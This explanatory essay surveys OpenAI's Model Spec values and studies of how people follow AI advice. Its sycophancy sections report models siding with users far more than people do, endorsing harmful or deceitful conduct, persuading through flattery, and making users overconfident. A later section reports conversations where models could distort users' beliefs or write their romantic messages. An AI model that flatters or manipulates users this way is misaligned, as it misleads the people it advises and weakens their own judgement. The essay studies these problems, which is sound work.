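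OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the instructions for its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

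OpenAI used to describe its aim somewhat differently. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and give critical feedback. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set the goal of maximising users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. A model can respect a user's autonomy by leaving her alone, but that does nothing to strengthen her ability to choose. The new wording therefore gives a model more reason to tell the smoker about the risk of a stroke. In practice the change may be small. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the two versions philosophically and practically similar.

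Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports a new example in which a model comparing job offers may use priorities the user has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets her correct them. This addresses the danger that London and Heidari describe, because a user who can see the adviser's estimate of her values can reject it. The article adds that a model may take a particular perspective if a user explicitly asks for one, but should not infer that she wants it just from a guess about what she would like to hear.

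The job example is easy because stating an assumption takes one sentence and annoys hardly anyone. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the update is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The smoker is more difficult, because respecting her agency and caring for her may call for different advice. Infobae reports that OpenAI expects its models to use judgement when they don't fully understand what people want. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The document is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's intentions than to what ChatGPT would tell the smoker.

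OpenAI has been firmer about teenagers. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. Under these principles, a model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or substance misuse and should encourage teenagers to involve parents and other trusted adults. Soft paternalists can accept this, because they do not expect a 14-year-old to choose as freely or knowledgeably as an adult. London and Heidari restrict their account to competent adults for simplicity.

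A rule that OpenAI added in October 2025 is harder to justify on those grounds. It discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the model, even if she sees it as a companion. OpenAI placed this rule at the "root" level, so nobody can override it in a conversation. A soft paternalist could defend it by saying that people come to rely on a model emotionally without choosing to, just as the security guard in Guangdong developed his ambition without choosing it. That defence doesn't cover an adult who has thought about the risks and wants a companion anyway. For her, the rule is hard paternalism, unless OpenAI has it for some reason other than her good.

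## How do people act on AI advice, and are they better off for it?

Developers' instructions to their models matter to a user only if she acts on what a model tells her. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured how often people do. The researchers, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults.

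Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that area. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups, and everyone talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight groups, participants discussed a personal problem in the area they had chosen, and in the ninth they discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the model's advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model had made suggestions about hobbies.

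The researchers later enlarged the trial to 6,474 adults and added two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026) reports that between 74.6% and 79.3% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% in the hobby group.

Across the eight advice groups, the researchers varied whether the model was told to put safety first, whether it was told to give advice that people could act on, and whether it had the participant's personal details. Only the personal details made a reliable difference in the original trial, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect could be larger for a commercial assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations, because it has far more personal information to use.

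In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were high. A language model rated the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the recommended actions were. But most of the problems were fairly minor, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as ending a marriage.

### No lasting gain in well-being

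Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and the like into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the gap had disappeared, and the advice groups were no better off than the hobby group. The enlarged trial had the same result.

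People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they hadn't. But the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, so it is weak evidence that the advice itself helped. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better, whatever the suggestion is.

The average could also stay the same if some people got much better and others got much worse. The researchers checked this with two short screening tests for depression and anxiety. Roughly 6% to 8% of participants got worse by a meaningful amount, and the rate was about the same in every group.

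These participants were better protected than ordinary users because a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary of the enlarged trial, the filter flagged 0.33% of replies. Without it, 73 people would have seen at least one flagged reply.

The result counts less against AI advice than it may seem to. The hobby group also had a pleasant conversation with an attentive chatbot, so the trial compares advice with chatting, not with having no conversation at all. Two to three weeks is also too soon to judge most career decisions. And well-being is only one of the things people want. If the user with the job offer moves so that she can pay for her mother's care, she may be more tired a month later and still have got what she wanted.

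Trials of longer use have had mixed results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app for students, in a randomised trial at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but more steeply among students who had the app. The app did more to improve positive feelings such as calm than to reduce anxiety or depression.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) had people talk to an AI over a month and varied how much it tried to form a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking versions temporarily improved people's mood. After a month, they had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the estimate rules out an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. An app with a specific purpose may do more good than a companionable chatbot, but neither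 trial compared the two.

### Following advice without changing course

The 75% figure is self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues point out that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Over half of the hobby group also reported following advice, though they had not come with a problem to solve, which suggests that people say yes to this question fairly easily.

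Even accurate answers wouldn't show how much the advice changed what people did. Suppose 100 people discuss their fitness with an AI, and it tells them all to walk more. Seventy were going to do so anyway, and five of the other 30 start because of the conversation. All 75 can truthfully say they followed the advice, but it changed what only five of them did. The hobby group can't show how many people in the trial acted because of the advice, since its members received different advice. The trial would have needed another group who named a problem and got no advice about it.

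The advice may have done more than confirm people's existing plans. People were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, and surprising advice is less likely to be something they already intended to do. But the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was, so this is only a correlation.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

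| | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI adviser | £25.80 |
| Human adviser | £28.30 |
| No adviser | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The reported figures are consistent with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1.

Participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The AI advisers wrote over eight times as many words per conversation as the human advisers, shared more facts about the charity and gave more reasons. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had, but the main results held among those who did believe it.

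Maier and colleagues partly attribute the similar donations to what the advisers recommended. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it had moved towards what the user wanted. This helps to explain why the AI had no more influence than a person, but not why people who received advice gave no more than people who received none, since both kinds of adviser suggested more, on average, than any group gave.

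The contrast with the British trial is smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had done what the AI recommended, while Maier and colleagues tested whether people with an adviser chose differently from people without one. Someone who already plans to give £30, and does so after hearing that it is a fine amount, has followed the advice without being influenced by it.

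Several other differences could matter:

- A donor already knows her options and has some idea of how generous she wants to be. Someone with a bad back may not know what would help, so an adviser has more to tell her.
- Conversations with the AI about the donation lasted about four minutes on average, compared with 20 in the British trial.
- Giving away more of the prize costs a participant money, while saying that she followed some advice costs her nothing.
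- A donation is a single number, whereas a long conversation about a problem may contain several suggestions, and following one of them may be enough for her to say yes.

Average donations also don't show changes that cancel out, as would happen if an adviser persuaded generous people to give less and others to give more. A few participants changed their donation by more than £50 after talking to an adviser, and most of them gave less.

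### When there is a standard to judge by

Unlike decisions about donations, many medical questions have a right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others could use any source they liked.

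Bean and colleagues found that the models, working alone from the full descriptions, identified a correct condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who got help from the models through conversation did much worse. The researchers conclude that people are better off searching online or using their own judgement. The transcripts show that the models usually mentioned at least one relevant condition, though less often than when they had the whole description. So useful information was being lost between the model and the user, as can happen when an explanation fails. All three models are now old, and current ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users.

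Financial advice can also be judged against a standard, if one accepts economists' account of how people should save. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated the lives of people who followed the answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that most of the simulated people over 30 built up meaningful savings and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000.

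That comparison overstates the benefit of the AI's advice, because the simulated people followed it fully for decades. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed that a plan that works when someone follows all of it can do harm when she follows only part of it. The advice had faults even when people followed it fully. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that the models adjusted spending poorly after a change in income and recommended drawing down savings too little in retirement.

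The models also discussed keeping money readily available in 83% of their answers, though only 6% of users had mentioned it. Raising it may have been useful, since the business students also left out objectives that mattered to them. But nobody asked these users whether they cared about easy access to their money, so it is unclear whether the models gave a helpful reminder or imposed a preference.

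### Telling people they are right

Myra Cheng and colleagues published a study of sycophancy in *Science* in March 2026. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that they put more than 3,000 requests for advice to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They added 2,000 questions based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the user 49% more often than people did. This is a relative increase, so if people had sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60.

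One person found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The most popular reply on Reddit said visitors were expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". In a further test with over 6,500 questions about irresponsible actions, the models endorsed harmful, deceitful or illegal conduct 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then had more than 2,400 people talk to either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

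If a user wants above all to keep a friendship, advice that makes her less willing to apologise probably works against her. But if she was in the right, the adviser was correct to agree with her, and an apology could even have prolonged the trouble. The experiment measured what people felt and were willing to do, but did not follow their friendships to see which advice turned out better.

Reddit is also a questionable standard. Maier and colleagues object that its users are expected to be argumentative, so models that are only as polite as most people might look like flatterers. (Van Nuenen, whose study found that models seldom suggest leaving a partner, had the same reservation about Reddit's relationship forum.) Their own experiment avoids this problem because the human advisers were ordinary participants with much the same instructions as the AI. The AI still affirmed what the user was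 doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Outright challenges were rare from both, at 0% for the AI and 3% for the humans.

Another test, from a benchmark called ELEPHANT, needs no human standard. It presents a model with a moral conflict from one person's side and then from the other's. *When the market asks no price* reports that models affirmed both sides in 48% of conflicts. Even when both people have a point, telling each of them that they did nothing wrong is of little use to either.

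Advice that agrees too readily may still be better than what people would otherwise get. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters with experience of giving advice compared AI replies with the top-voted replies on Reddit, without knowing which were which. They ranked the AI replies higher overall and thought them warmer and more effective. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. However, the raters were not the people seeking advice, and nobody checked later whether the advice had worked.

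### Can users tell when advice is bad?

A user could protect herself from a poor adviser by noticing its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. People in an earlier test got only 47% of these questions right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. After each discussion, participants could change their answer.

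In the first four discussions, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then tested whether it could still persuade them in the fifth.

| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants saw the correct answers** | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| **Participants did not see them** | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

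People who saw the correct answer after each discussion learned to distrust a bad adviser. Those who did not were persuaded about as often by an AI that had misled them four times as by one that had been right every time. Participants began with high trust and lowered it only when they had evidence of mistakes.

People can't check most personal advice against a correct answer. If a user turns down a job on an AI's recommendation, she never finds out how it would have gone. She may conclude that the adviser was right because her life is pleasant enough, although it might have been better if she had taken the job. These experiments therefore give some reason to worry about personal decisions, even though they used quiz questions and the adviser was deliberately trying to persuade.

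Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the humans' 65% of the time, and a good record increased trust more for the AI than for a person. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people were also more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them during the conversation, although sycophancy as a whole made no clear difference.

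Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, who asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, people working alone declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult an AI declined 3%. Across the experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, and confidence rose.

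*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which the researchers picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the result in the title may not hold for AI advice in general. The more important finding is that people stopped suspending judgement. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made them more cautious, but did not remove the effect. For a user deciding about a job, "I don't know yet" may be the best answer available, because she could visit the city or call a future colleague before replying.

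In an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett, people seldom adopted AI moral advice that came with bad reasons (*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, cited in *Tailored to you*, 2026). In another of their studies, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but both persuaded them equally well. Maier and colleagues found that people preferred the AI advisers, but again the type of adviser made no difference to what they did. People's ratings of an adviser therefore seem to be a poor guide to how much it will influence them.

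### Sharing the user's reasons but not her decision

An adviser can share a user's values and still disagree with her about what to do. Suppose she values her family above her career and is deciding whether to accept a promotion. The adviser might tell her to decline it to have time with her children, or to accept it because the extra money would help her look after them. It might also tell her to decline because a better offer will come along. Her values seem to favour that decision too, but the adviser's reason for it is unrelated to them.

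Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. Three AI advisers replied to each. One agreed with both the participant's reasons and the decision her values favoured, one agreed only with the decision, and one agreed only with the reasons. When choosing whom to ask, participants picked the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, 8.3 percentage points more often than the one that agreed on both and 10.1 points more often than the decision-only adviser.

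This evidence suggests that people want more from an adviser than agreement. They may find it more useful to hear how their own values could support the other option. Disagreeing in this way respects a user's aims, because it questions only how she pursues them.

The researchers inferred participants' decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking them what they would do. A participant who puts family first may well think that accepting the promotion is the best way to look after her children. For her, the adviser that was supposed to disagree actually agreed on everything. The same value can lead to different actions, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is hard to tell how many participants were really choosing an adviser that opposed them.

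The preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisers a task, such as drafting a message. They then moved towards the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. The share who chose no adviser rose from 12% when they considered consulting one to 38% when they considered letting one act on their behalf. A user can ignore advice she disagrees with, but she may not be able to undo an action the AI has taken for her.

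### What happens in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, rather than putting people in situations that researchers designed, as experiments do. The team used an automated system to look for conversations that might leave people less in charge of their own lives. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

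They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come first when she cares more about the forest, or write a public comment for her that does not express what she thinks.

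Asking an AI what to do is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill. A sailor who relies on GPS may no longer be able to navigate by the stars, but he still gets where he wants to go. This definition of disempowerment is closer than a well-being score to the question of whether advice serves a user's own aims.

Actual disempowerment is also much harder to measure. A transcript seldom shows what the user values or did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Signs that a user was severely vulnerable appeared in about one in 300.

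These rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. The overall rate understates the risk for people who want personal advice, because many conversations with Claude are about other things. Anthropic reported that people ask for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations. If every conversation with severe potential to distort beliefs were among those, the rate there could be as high as one in 60. The true rate is probably lower, because some of those severe cases must have been about other subjects.

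In one pattern, users had Claude write all their romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is some direct evidence that the help did not serve their aims. The data would miss users who regretted a message but never told Claude, as well as those who were glad they had sent theirs.

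Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. The models may have changed, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

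A thumbs up shows that the user liked the reply when she read it, but not whether she acted on it or what she would think of it a month later. This matters because developers use people's ratings to train their models. The researchers found that even a model trained to pick out helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes picked the one with more potential to disempower the user. People may also sometimes want to hand over a decision, which is not necessarily a mistake.

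### Testing whether advice served the user's aims

Users can prefer a less helpful adviser and follow its advice more often. Suppose 200 users each have a job offer, and 140 are leaning towards the choice that best serves their own aims. A flattering adviser tells all 200 to do what they already lean towards. They all follow its advice, and the 140 who would have chosen well without it still do.

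A second adviser recommends the right choice to 90% of the users, whichever way they are leaning. It gives unwelcome advice to 68 users, contradicting 14 who were right and 54 who were wrong. If half of those 68 change their minds, 160 users choose well, 20 more than before. But only 83% of users follow its advice, compared with 100% for the flatterer.

| | Flattering adviser | More accurate adviser |
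|---|---|---|
| Users who follow the advice | 100% | 83% |
| Users it contradicts | 0 | 68 |
| Users who choose well by their own aims | 140 | 160 |

If researchers recorded only whether people followed the advice or how much they liked it, they would rank the flattering adviser first. To find out which adviser was better, they would have to know what each user wanted. Before she talked to anyone, they could ask her to write down her aims and how she would trade them off. They could then assign users at random to an adviser or to none, check what each user did using more than her own account, and ask her later how things had turned out.

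The randomised trial of older Americans choosing health insurance came closer to this than most studies, since it had a group without the software and recorded which plans people bought. But the expert scores seemed to change how people weighed a plan's features. A trial of career advice would have the same difficulty, and it would need to last a year or more instead of three weeks. The researchers should therefore compare the results with both the aims each user wrote down at the start and her aims at the end.
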